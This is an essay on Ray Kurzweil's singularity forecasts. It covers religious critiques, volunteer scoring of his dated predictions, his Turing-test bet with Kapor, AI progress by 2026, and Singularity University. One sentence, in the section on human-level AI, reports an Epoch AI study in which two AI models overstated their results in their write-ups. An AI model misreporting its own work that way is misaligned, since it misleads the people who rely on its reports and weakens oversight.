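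In The New York Review of Books in November 2011, the British philosopher John Gray looked for older sources of Kurzweil's ideas. The idea that a person is really a spark of consciousness in a mortal body appears in Platonism and in some versions of Christianity. The idea that a single event is about to transform the world comes from apocalyptic myth. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had imagined matter becoming more and more conscious until the whole universe is one self-aware being, which is close to Kurzweil's sixth epoch. In HuffPost's *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?*, Gray adds that similar ideas were common in Russia about a century ago. Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian who died in 1903, taught that sons have a duty to resurrect their fathers through science, which is very close to Kurzweil's plan for his own father, Fredric.

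Gray concedes that these resemblances "do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments." He objects more strongly to Kurzweil's use of evolution. Kurzweil writes that evolution moves toward greater order, that this is progress, and that the purpose of human life is to continue it. But natural selection has no goal, and calling one of its results progress is a value judgment that can't be derived from biology.

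Kurzweil's forecast about computers doesn't depend on evolution having a goal, but belief in a goal may have affected his evidence. *Machines of Loving Grace* points out that the biological milestones on his chart are mostly steps toward human beings. Such a list is bound to lead up to the recent past, because humans are a recent species. An entomologist who listed the main steps toward ants would reach the first ants more than 100 million years ago and might find little to add after that.

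Gray also doubts that anyone should want the future Kurzweil describes. He thinks love and courage depend on people being separate, which they would no longer be if minds merged into one vast intelligence. He expects an uploaded mind to lack whatever a program can't represent. It would also depend on computers that wear out and on a civilization that war or climate change could destroy. Kurzweil acknowledges part of this, writing that software does not necessarily last forever.

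### Geraci's study

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the most detailed comparison. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he studied popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec and interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he compares the popular books with ancient texts such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

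| | Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then die |
| What will end it | God's plan | The evolution of technology |
| The new world | A heavenly kingdom | Virtual worlds, and eventually a thinking universe |
| The new people | Angelic bodies | Uploaded minds |
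| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |

In both columns the change is inevitable, good and coming soon. Geraci thinks the authors are honest about their spiritual aims and that commentators have overlooked these aims.

The resemblance to religion is real, but any forecast of a great improvement would share part of it, because it has to describe something bad, a way to end it and a better world afterward. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. It promised that human effort would deliver people from an ancient plague while most of them were still alive to see it, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Uploading and the return of the dead are much more specific resemblances, so they are better evidence for Geraci's argument.

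Geraci goes further and claims that the beliefs come from the influence of Jewish and Christian ideas on Western culture. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in made objects as well as in trees and rivers, and priests sometimes performed rites when factories installed their first robots. Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcomed robots as companions and did not develop the same hope of escaping the body. But he compares only two cultures, which differ in many other ways. Also, Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is one of the best-known believers in the singularity, and predicted in 2017 that it would come within thirty years.

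Geraci has better evidence of the books' influence. Kurzweil testified to the US Congress in favor of a law to fund nanotechnology, which passed in 2003, and a congressional committee's 2007 report on nanotechnology discussed the singularity. Geraci doubts the forecasts, and writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books "don't have much track record at producing apocalyptic outcomes."

### Gebru and Torres

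Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres group belief in the singularity with related ideas under the name TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading intelligence through space, and rationalism refers to the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

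In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match people at almost any task. They trace the ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and say that its racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among people working on AGI. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their systems already do. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested for safety.

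Some of the historical links are solid. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. People in many of the later groups knew one another. For example, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were both active on the Extropians' mailing list, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

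James Hughes, a sociologist who helped run that association, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh answered an early version of the argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignored the many left-wing transhumanists, who want governments to make new technology available to everybody. Similarly, Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement.

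This is a good objection when it comes to policy. Kurzweil looks forward to superhuman AI, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building it. Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that both men still believe such a machine would decide humanity's future, and that this belief draws attention away from ordinary harms. The link to eugenics is weaker as an argument against the forecast. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, developed the standard measure of correlation, but psychologists are not wrong to use it to study stress.

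### Kurzweil's answer

In the film, Kurzweil says that religions also look forward to a great transformation, eternal life and the return of the dead. He attributes the similarity to goals that all of humanity shares, and he sees technology as a way to reach them. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that he began studying trends to work out when to bring his inventions to market, not to find a substitute for religion. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, an admirer writing as Singularity Utopia (2011) goes further, calling the singularity the opposite of religion because it depends on confidence in human powers instead of supernatural ones.

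Kurzweil uses religious language for his own conclusions. He argues that evolution produces ever greater knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Believers describe God as having all of these without limit, so evolution "moves inexorably toward this conception of God," though it never reaches it. He therefore regards freeing human thought from biology as a spiritual undertaking. At the end of *Transcendent Man*, he asks whether God exists and answers, "Not yet."

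These positions are consistent, since a person can predict the price of computing from past prices and also find the result sacred. But the evidence for them is very different. Kurzweil has a century of data on the cost of computation but no such data on love or beauty, and cheaper computation does not obviously produce more of either.

### The believers and the evidence

A forecast's resemblance to religion may help explain why people believe it, but can't show that the forecast is false. The resemblance is a reason to check whether believers weigh evidence fairly, especially on questions where they badly want a particular answer.

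Shermer is suspicious of any prophet who expects the biggest event in history to come within the prophet's own lifetime, because people tend to think their own generation is special. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. Shermer's suspicion is a reason to ask for good evidence, but some generation has to live through each great change, as people did when the first atomic bombs exploded. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI for this bias and found no tendency for the dates to fall near the end of the forecaster's expected life. However, more than a third of the forecasts put AI between 15 and 25 years away, whenever they were made. This suggests that many people choose a date that is close enough to be exciting but won't soon prove them wrong.

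Kurzweil's own record is more concerning. In 2024 he still expected the singularity in 2045, although the price of computing had fallen much more slowly than his calculation of that date required. Scientific American's reviewer noticed that he treats his errors as predictions that have not come true yet. He also tends to attribute disagreement to feelings. In the film, he says people find his ideas threatening.

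There is less evidence about his readers. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30 percent had read at least one book of the kind he studied. People who answer such a survey may be unusually interested in the subject, and critics read these books too. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, and most of its contributors thought it was very distant or impossible.

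Committed believers are mostly not religious in the usual sense. In a survey of the World Transhumanist Association's members in the mid-2000s, Hughes found that about 62 percent were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular, and about 24 percent were religious or spiritual. The secular majority could be people for whom the singularity replaced a lost faith, or equally people who never had a faith and found the technical argument convincing. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to ask members what they had believed before.

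Familiarity with science fiction also seems to matter. In studies published in 2018, the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked people what they thought of a scientist who uploads his mind. People who knew more science fiction approved more, and those who cared most about purity, a value that many religions teach, approved less. Approving of uploading is not the same as believing in it, but the result is some evidence against the idea that uploading appeals mainly to religious feelings.

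Kurzweil's forecast about AI now has support beyond a small group of enthusiasts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued without disruption. A year earlier the date had been 2060. The researchers had seen systems such as ChatGPT in the meantime, and people with a fixed creed would not be expected to change their opinion so much after new evidence. The survey did not cover Kurzweil's forecasts about mind uploading or bringing back the dead.

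## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have been scored

Kurzweil attaches dates to his forecasts, which makes them easier to check than Toffler's, most of which had none. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters on life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. They are written in the present tense and make many claims about computers, schools, medicine, war and the economy.

Estimates of the share of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that came true range from 30 to 94 percent. The people who checked the predictions disagreed less about what the world was like in 2009 than about what the predictions meant, how to count one that was half right, and how late one could come true and still count.

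### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, the former advocacy director of the Singularity Institute, listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year and that 89 of them were "entirely correct." He called another 13 "essentially correct," meaning they would come true within a few years. By his count, three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one, which he said was a joke, was wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct gives a score of 94 percent.

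That October, Kurzweil (2010) published a full review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, for a score of 86 percent. He had divided the text into more predictions than in his earlier count, and the number rated partially correct had risen from 3 to 17.

The review gives a verdict on each prediction and some evidence, often a product already on sale. Such evidence works well for predictions that a technology would exist, but badly for predictions that it would be common. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct, partly because a chip with several cores could count as several computers. He also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would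 be in common use, although he cited a forecast that chips with the main new stacking technology would make up only 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

Lateness is harder to judge, because when growth is exponential a prediction can miss by a large amount and still be only a few years late. Kurzweil had predicted that the best supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong," and Kurzweil answered that IBM was building such a machine for 2012. Both were describing the same error. The IBM machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer of late 2010. If speed doubles every year, a factor of eight is only three years of growth, though somebody who needed the computer in 2009 would care more about the missing speed.

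John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, criticized the January tally in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum. His best example is a talk from February 2005, in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Kurzweil could claim success if he meant that phones and other small devices would take over many of the functions of computers. But in that sense the prediction was already true when he made it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

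Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil read his predictions loosely or literally, depending on which suited the prediction. He told critics not to take "personal computer" too literally, since an iPod is a computer and is personal. But he relied on the exact wording when defending a prediction about displays in eyeglasses, pointing out that he had never said they would be common. In another passage, a fictional woman from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have eliminated most cancers as a major killer, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict that. He therefore can't be blamed that it didn't happen, though he could have taken credit if it had.

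Rennie's complaint that the successful predictions were unoriginal is less convincing. Kurzweil is often praised for predicting in a 1990 book that people would use computer networks for everyday tasks. Rennie replies that the French were already doing so through Minitel, a national system with almost three million terminals in 1987. But the newspaper article he cites for this figure opened with a lament that the same vision had failed in the United States. An American who predicted in 1990 that it would succeed took a real risk of being wrong.

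Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also reviewed the predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong. *The New Atlantis*'s favorite was the claim that computing had brought "continued economic expansion," since 2009 was a year of deep recession. In the prediction's defense, the American economy was almost a fifth larger in 2009 than in 1999.

### The volunteers' scores

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, wanted judges other than Kurzweil and his critics. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false.

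Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years to come true, until the end of 2011. He told volunteers to ask whether a person who believed a statement in 1999 could have profited from it. He also told them not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt, but not to mark a statement down for being obvious.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) reported 531 assessments of Kurzweil's predictions by nine volunteers. They judged the prediction true or weakly true in 42 percent of the assessments and false or weakly false in 46 percent, and could not decide in the rest. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where people earned points for volunteering, was harsher, with 30 percent of its assessments true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. The nine volunteers' assessments are better evidence, because the Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to judge. Armstrong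 concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment."

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. Kurzweil did much worse this time. The volunteers chose true or weakly true in about 24 percent of the assessments and outright false in half.

The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and judged all of them false. For example, Kurzweil had expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images, and virtual touch to be fully convincing. The statement they rated truest was that a human underclass would still be an issue, followed by one that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but still worry about privacy. Commenters thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware. Neural networks were in wide use by 2019,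 as he had predicted, but nobody was making computers out of carbon nanotubes.

Some readers suggested that Kurzweil was right about what would happen and wrong only about when. If he is always ten years early, his picture of 2019 should fit 2029. If progress runs at half the speed he expects, that picture should fit 2039, and his errors will keep growing. A prediction can also come true late for an unrelated reason. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and classes would be held remotely in 2019. They were not, but many were in 2020 because of a pandemic.

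The programmer Dan Luu objected that Armstrong's pooled votes do not show how many predictions came true, because a split vote on one prediction adds to both the true and the false totals. Luu instead averaged the votes for each of the 105 statements about 2019, and only 3 of them, or 3 percent, came out as true. But averaging moves disputed statements toward the middle of the scale, which reduces the share rated false as well as the share rated true. By Luu's method, 32 statements, or 30 percent, came out as false, compared with 50 percent of the pooled votes.

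Luu also complained that volunteers had skipped statements. This matters less for the predictions for 2019, where volunteers completed 86 percent of all possible assessments, than for the predictions for 2009, where they completed about a third and one person supplied 172 of the 531. However, the results barely changed when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight.

| Who judged | Predictions for | Number | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
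|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Luu also scored a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which other writers had cited as proof of 86 percent accuracy, and found that 7 percent were correct. This figure is not comparable with the other scores because the list draws on several books and Luu interpreted the predictions strictly.

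### Three predictions worked through

Before he recruited anyone, Armstrong scored ten randomly chosen predictions himself, and several LessWrong readers then scored the same ten. Armstrong judged five true to some extent. One reader judged four true and thought that was generous, while another judged 10 to 20 percent true. Three of the predictions show why the scores differed.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Armstrong | The strictest reader |
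|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct | Weakly true | False |
| Most text comes from dictation | Partially correct | False | False |
| Spoken-language interfaces are everywhere | Partially correct | Weakly true | False |

Kurzweil wrote that "cables are disappearing," and that communication between components such as mice, microphones, displays and printers "uses short-distance wireless technology." In his review he marked this correct, noting that he had not said the cables would be gone. Armstrong's own desk was full of cables, but he gave credit for the trend. The strictest reader pointed out that most mice, displays and printers still had wires. Another reader judged each component separately and found Kurzweil right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the rest. The verdict depends on whether the judge treats the main prediction as the disappearance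 of cables, which even a modest trend would confirm, or the use of wireless communication between components, which had not yet become the norm.

The prediction about dictation is much clearer. Kurzweil wrote, "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition." He added that the software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists and that people would still use keyboards. The first two claims were false in 2009. Kurzweil admitted that dictation did not produce most text, but he still marked the prediction partially correct because a popular dictation app for the iPhone had come out that December. A judge who scored the three claims separately could also find him one-third right, since people did still use keyboards.

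Kurzweil also wrote that "language user interfaces," which understand spoken requests, would be ubiquitous and handle simple business transactions. They would often have animated personalities, so that making a reservation would be like a video call with a simulated person. Armstrong judged this prediction at least as generously as Kurzweil, who conceded that these interfaces were not yet ubiquitous and probably would not be for several years. Armstrong thought the passage described Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, almost perfectly, apart from the animated face. Apple did not build Siri into the iPhone until October 2011, so it counts only because of the two extra years. The strictest reader marked the prediction false even supposing that such assistants were everywhere, because they did not often have animated personalities and using one was not much like a video call.

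### What a fair test would need

Most of these disputes would not have arisen if Kurzweil had specified in advance what would count as a correct prediction. He could have written that by the end of 2009 more than half of the printers, mice and displays sold in the United States would work without a cable, and named the sales figures that would settle it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks does something like this with predictions about self-driving cars and other technologies. Brooks (2020) marks each prediction green if it was right, red if it was too pessimistic and blue if it was too optimistic. The colors also show whether a forecaster errs more often toward optimism or pessimism, which can't be seen from a single percentage.

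Some of Kurzweil's predictions are precise enough to test. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu points out that he started from the claim that medicine was already adding almost half a year annually, when the American figure was about 0.2 years. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, which was then thirteen years away.

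A fair test also needs probabilities, because a forecaster who is 60 percent sure should be wrong fairly often. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Excluding undecided votes, about 48 percent of the assessments by Armstrong's volunteers put Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on the true side. If 48 percent of the predictions came true and Kurzweil had been 90 percent sure of each, his Brier score would be 0.43. Lower scores are better, and someone who gave every prediction a 50 percent chance would score 0.25. But that person would have needed Kurzweil's list, and thinking of the possibilities is a large part of a futurist's work. A poor score would therefore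 show that Kurzweil was overconfident, but his ideas could still be useful.

Predictions are harder to score when they express likelihood in words instead of numbers. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that studied their record, finds it hard to imagine that they expected 90 to 95 percent of such radical ideas to come true. They may have meant something weaker by "very likely", but nobody can now find out.

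The hardest part of a fair test is comparing predictions with what other people expected at the time. A forecaster can get a perfect record by choosing safe predictions, as the economist Bryan Caplan did in Luu's survey, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims. Kahn and Wiener are a better comparison for Kurzweil. Experts who judged their list for the researcher Richard Albright in 2002 found about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Some of Kurzweil's success may therefore come from his subject.

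LessWrong readers proposed two other controls. One was to show some judges a prediction and others its opposite. If both groups tend to agree with what they are shown, their rates of agreement will add up to more than 100 percent, and the excess measures how readily judges say yes. The other was to score the predictions of Joseph McMoneagle, who claims psychic powers and published a book of forecasts in 1998. He expected the average computer of 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what was common by then. He would have avoided that mistake by extending exponential trends, as Kurzweil does.

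Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, judged the forecasts of the earlier science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein to be "mediocre" as a group but not "hopeless," and he put Kurzweil between mediocre and fine. Luu thinks this is too kind, because Karnofsky counted weakly true predictions as successes. But the volunteers' scores for 2009 support Karnofsky. Kurzweil got about two-fifths of his predictions right, which is far below the 86 percent he claimed but respectable for such specific statements made ten years ahead.

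### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil has made one prediction under terms fixed in advance. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on the site Long Bets. Wired reported that year that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly created the site because people tend to remember only the forecasts that came true. According to the entry for *Bet 1* (2002), the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

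Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each exchange text messages with four candidates, a computer and three people, for two hours apiece. This comes to 24 hours of interviews. The people try to seem human, and everyone may invent a life story. The computer then has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

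Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, so the rules also exclude anyone with intelligence enhanced by machines or genetic engineering. A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people who represent their views, hold two seats and choose a neutral third member. Kurzweil may call for a test before 2029 if he raises the money for it.

The rules require at least three trials per session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. A computer with a 30 percent chance of fooling any one judge would have about a 22 percent chance of fooling at least two out of three in a single trial, but a 52 percent chance of doing so at least once in three trials. The ranking test would make passing harder, but before the first interview the committee would still have to decide how many trials the computer must pass.

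Kurzweil has not been eager to claim victory early. In 2014 the organizers of a London contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of the judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil tried the program, found it poor and posted the transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he did not claim the money and expected a long period of dubious claims.

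Kurzweil has also considered narrowly losing the bet. In a film he made about his ideas, an AI named Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He agrees that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his own view of the future would be "essentially correct," since he takes Kapor to think that a machine will pass centuries from now or never. He has a point, because a pass in 2033 would be good evidence against that view, but Kapor bet only on 2029. If each man had published his probabilities for 2029, 2040 and 2100, a pass in 2033 could be used to judge whose view was better.

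### Passing the Turing test

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported the strongest result so far. They recruited 284 people, some students and others from an online panel. A judge chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then had to choose which was the person. Judges who could not tell the difference would choose the AI half the time.

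| AI system | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to do the same | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o with minimal instructions | 21% |

In a study published in *PNAS* in May 2026, judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a real person correctly identified the person only 27 percent of the time. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5 also passed, and that one judge who mistook GPT-4.5 for the person said it had "human vibes." *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), an article in The Week, also reported that AI had passed.

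The study meets the standard Turing described in 1950, an average judge and five minutes of questions, but not the terms of the bet. A judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, set puzzles and wait for contradictions. The committee would also choose its judges, whereas the study's judges picked ELIZA, a program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, as the human in almost a quarter of its games. The same model's score rose from 36 to 73 percent when the researchers gave it a personality to play. The result therefore measures skill at imitation, which is not the same as intelligence, since passing requires a machine to hide abilities such as fast multiplication.

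The bet appears to be still open, with no session held under its rules by December 2026. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a running forecast with 524 contributors, has put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 percent. Forecasters on the same site were more cautious about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. Their median estimate for an AI passing it was April 2029, but they gave about a one in four chance that none would do so before the end of 2033.

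Many researchers no longer care much whether a machine passes the Turing test. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from an AI center at Cambridge, notes that the field largely abandoned the test as a benchmark years ago and describes an article in *Science* that proposes other ways to measure progress.

### Human-level AI by 2029

In a passage that AI Impacts quotes from his 2005 book, Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test as a sign of "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans," so his forecast covers more than conversation. By late 2026 machines could imitate people well, but their other abilities had grown so unevenly that no single date for human-level AI fits all of them.

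AI has passed most human experts in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the early work, and Anthropic's AI, Claude, did much of the rest. A computer has checked every step of the proof.

AI has done less well at inventing ways to improve AI, the ability that Kurzweil's account of what follows 2029 depends on most. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. One likely reason for the contrast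 is that a computer can check a proof at once, while testing a training method takes long and expensive experiments.

Some people in the industry think the forecast has already come true. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reports that the details of a test can greatly affect the score. On a benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

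Other forecasters still disagree by a decade or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had expected this to take much longer, but changed position largely because of the progress in mathematics. Later that month, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for the automation of all work, and a chance of about 20 percent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Both set a higher bar than Kurzweil's forecast, which requires AI to match only an ordinary person.

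How bold the forecast was depends on what experts expected when Kurzweil made it, but there seems to be no proper survey from 1999 or 2005. Kurzweil often recalls that experts at a Stanford conference held soon after the 1999 book thought human-level AI would take about a hundred years, but this is his own account and it makes him look good. The nearest thing to a survey is a poll on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, taken at a July 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of those who answered, 41 percent said in more than fifty years, another 41 percent said never, and fewer than one in ten said within twenty-five years.

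Expert opinion on this question may deserve more weight than people once thought. In their 2012 study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' dates were much like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. But the experts at the 2006 conference were almost certainly too pessimistic. Kurzweil also avoided the common habit of always predicting AI in about twenty years. In 1999 he set his date thirty years ahead, and he has not changed it since. Even if Erdil's median proves right and Kurzweil was about eleven years early, four-fifths of the people who answered in 2006 will have been further off.

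## Singularity University and the businesses around Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil has helped found a school, a hedge fund, a supplement company and a robotics company, and most of them do better when people take his forecasts seriously. The best known is the school, Singularity University, an unaccredited company that sells short courses to executives.

### A summer school at NASA

Peter Diamandis had the idea for Singularity University after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, and he and Kurzweil founded it as a nonprofit in 2008. Diamandis also runs the X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for feats such as private spaceflight. Kurzweil, the university's first chancellor, announced it at the TED conference in February 2009. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, about forty students would spend the first summer in dormitories at NASA's Ames campus in Silicon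 Valley, and the founders hoped for 120 the next year. Kurzweil wanted the students to apply fast-improving technologies to health, poverty and "democratization." Google, Autodesk, Nokia and the biotechnology company Genentech gave money.

IEEE Spectrum reported that by 2010 the school was charging $25,000 for its ten-week graduate program and $15,000 for a nine-day course for executives. Executives therefore paid between four and five times as much per day as graduate students.

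The graduate students heard lectures on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other subjects, then worked in teams on projects that might help a billion people within ten years. Some of the projects became companies. Getaround, from the first summer, let people rent out their own cars. It went public in 2022 but closed its American car-sharing business in 2025. Matternet, from 2011, set out to fly medicine by drone to places without roads, and found regular customers in Swiss and American hospitals. Neither has come close to a billion users. But most startups fail, and two that lasted more than a decade are a respectable result for a summer school, though students this ambitious might have founded companies anyway.

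### From nonprofit to company

In 2012 the school began converting to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. This allowed it to raise money from investors, and in 2018 it announced a $32 million funding round that included Boeing.

In February of the same year, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an investigation of Singularity University that covered an allegation that a teacher had sexually assaulted a student, theft involving an executive, and complaints of discrimination. Some faculty were also unhappy about the growing emphasis on profit, and Google had stopped an annual grant of $1.5 million. In November 2019 the chief executive, Rob Nail, stepped down after eight years, and the company planned to cut staff. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* repeats Bloomberg's description of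 "an extended decline."

In early 2021, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Diamandis had held a conference near Los Angeles despite local restrictions on gatherings. He had relied on frequent COVID-19 tests to keep the largely unmasked participants safe, but the virus spread among them, and he apologized.

These events reflect badly on the organization's management, but they have little bearing on whether technology is accelerating. The pandemic conference is more relevant to that question, because Diamandis trusted a technical solution more than it deserved.

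### The five-day program in 2026

The company's main business is now a five-day course at a hotel in Mountain View, California. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* lists a price of $15,900 for October 2026, including meals but not the hotel room. Per day, that is nearly twice the 2010 price, or about a quarter more after inflation. With 120 places, a full course would bring in about $1.9 million before any group discounts. Sessions run from eight in the morning to nine at night. The speakers announced for October include Rob Nail but not Kurzweil.

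The sales material draws heavily on Kurzweil's theory. Singularity University tells prospective customers, "The world is accelerating. Most strategies aren't," and adds that humanity is on track for 20,000 years of technological progress in the next century.

Kurzweil predicted 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century, but the school applies his figure to the hundred years starting now. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he assumes, the figure still holds, because every hundred-year period brings the same multiple of its starting rate. The school could make the same claim in 2040, and customers may not realize that they could have heard it a quarter of a century ago.

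The course depends on the theory much less than the advertising does. Of the 23 sessions in a recent program, three have "exponential" in their titles and none mentions the singularity. Participants learn how AI works, hear about biotechnology and quantum computing, practice negotiating over privacy, and build prototypes in a competition. A manager who rejected nearly all of Kurzweil's forecasts could still find most of this useful.

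The school cites a survey of participants as evidence that the course works: 92 percent said it had helped their personal or professional development, and 80 percent said they had applied what they learned. These are the opinions of people who had chosen the course and who, or whose employers, had spent a lot of money on it. They do not show that participants became better at anticipating change. The school could test this by asking participants for a few dozen dated forecasts before and after the course, and giving the same questions to managers who had applied for a later session.

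### Kurzweil's other interests

| Business or employer | Since | Kurzweil's role | Product or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FatKat | 1999 | Founder | Investment software and a hedge fund |
| Ray & Terry's Longevity Products, later Transcend | 2004 | Co-founder and chief executive | Vitamins and other supplements |
| Google | 2012 | Engineer and researcher | Software that understands language |
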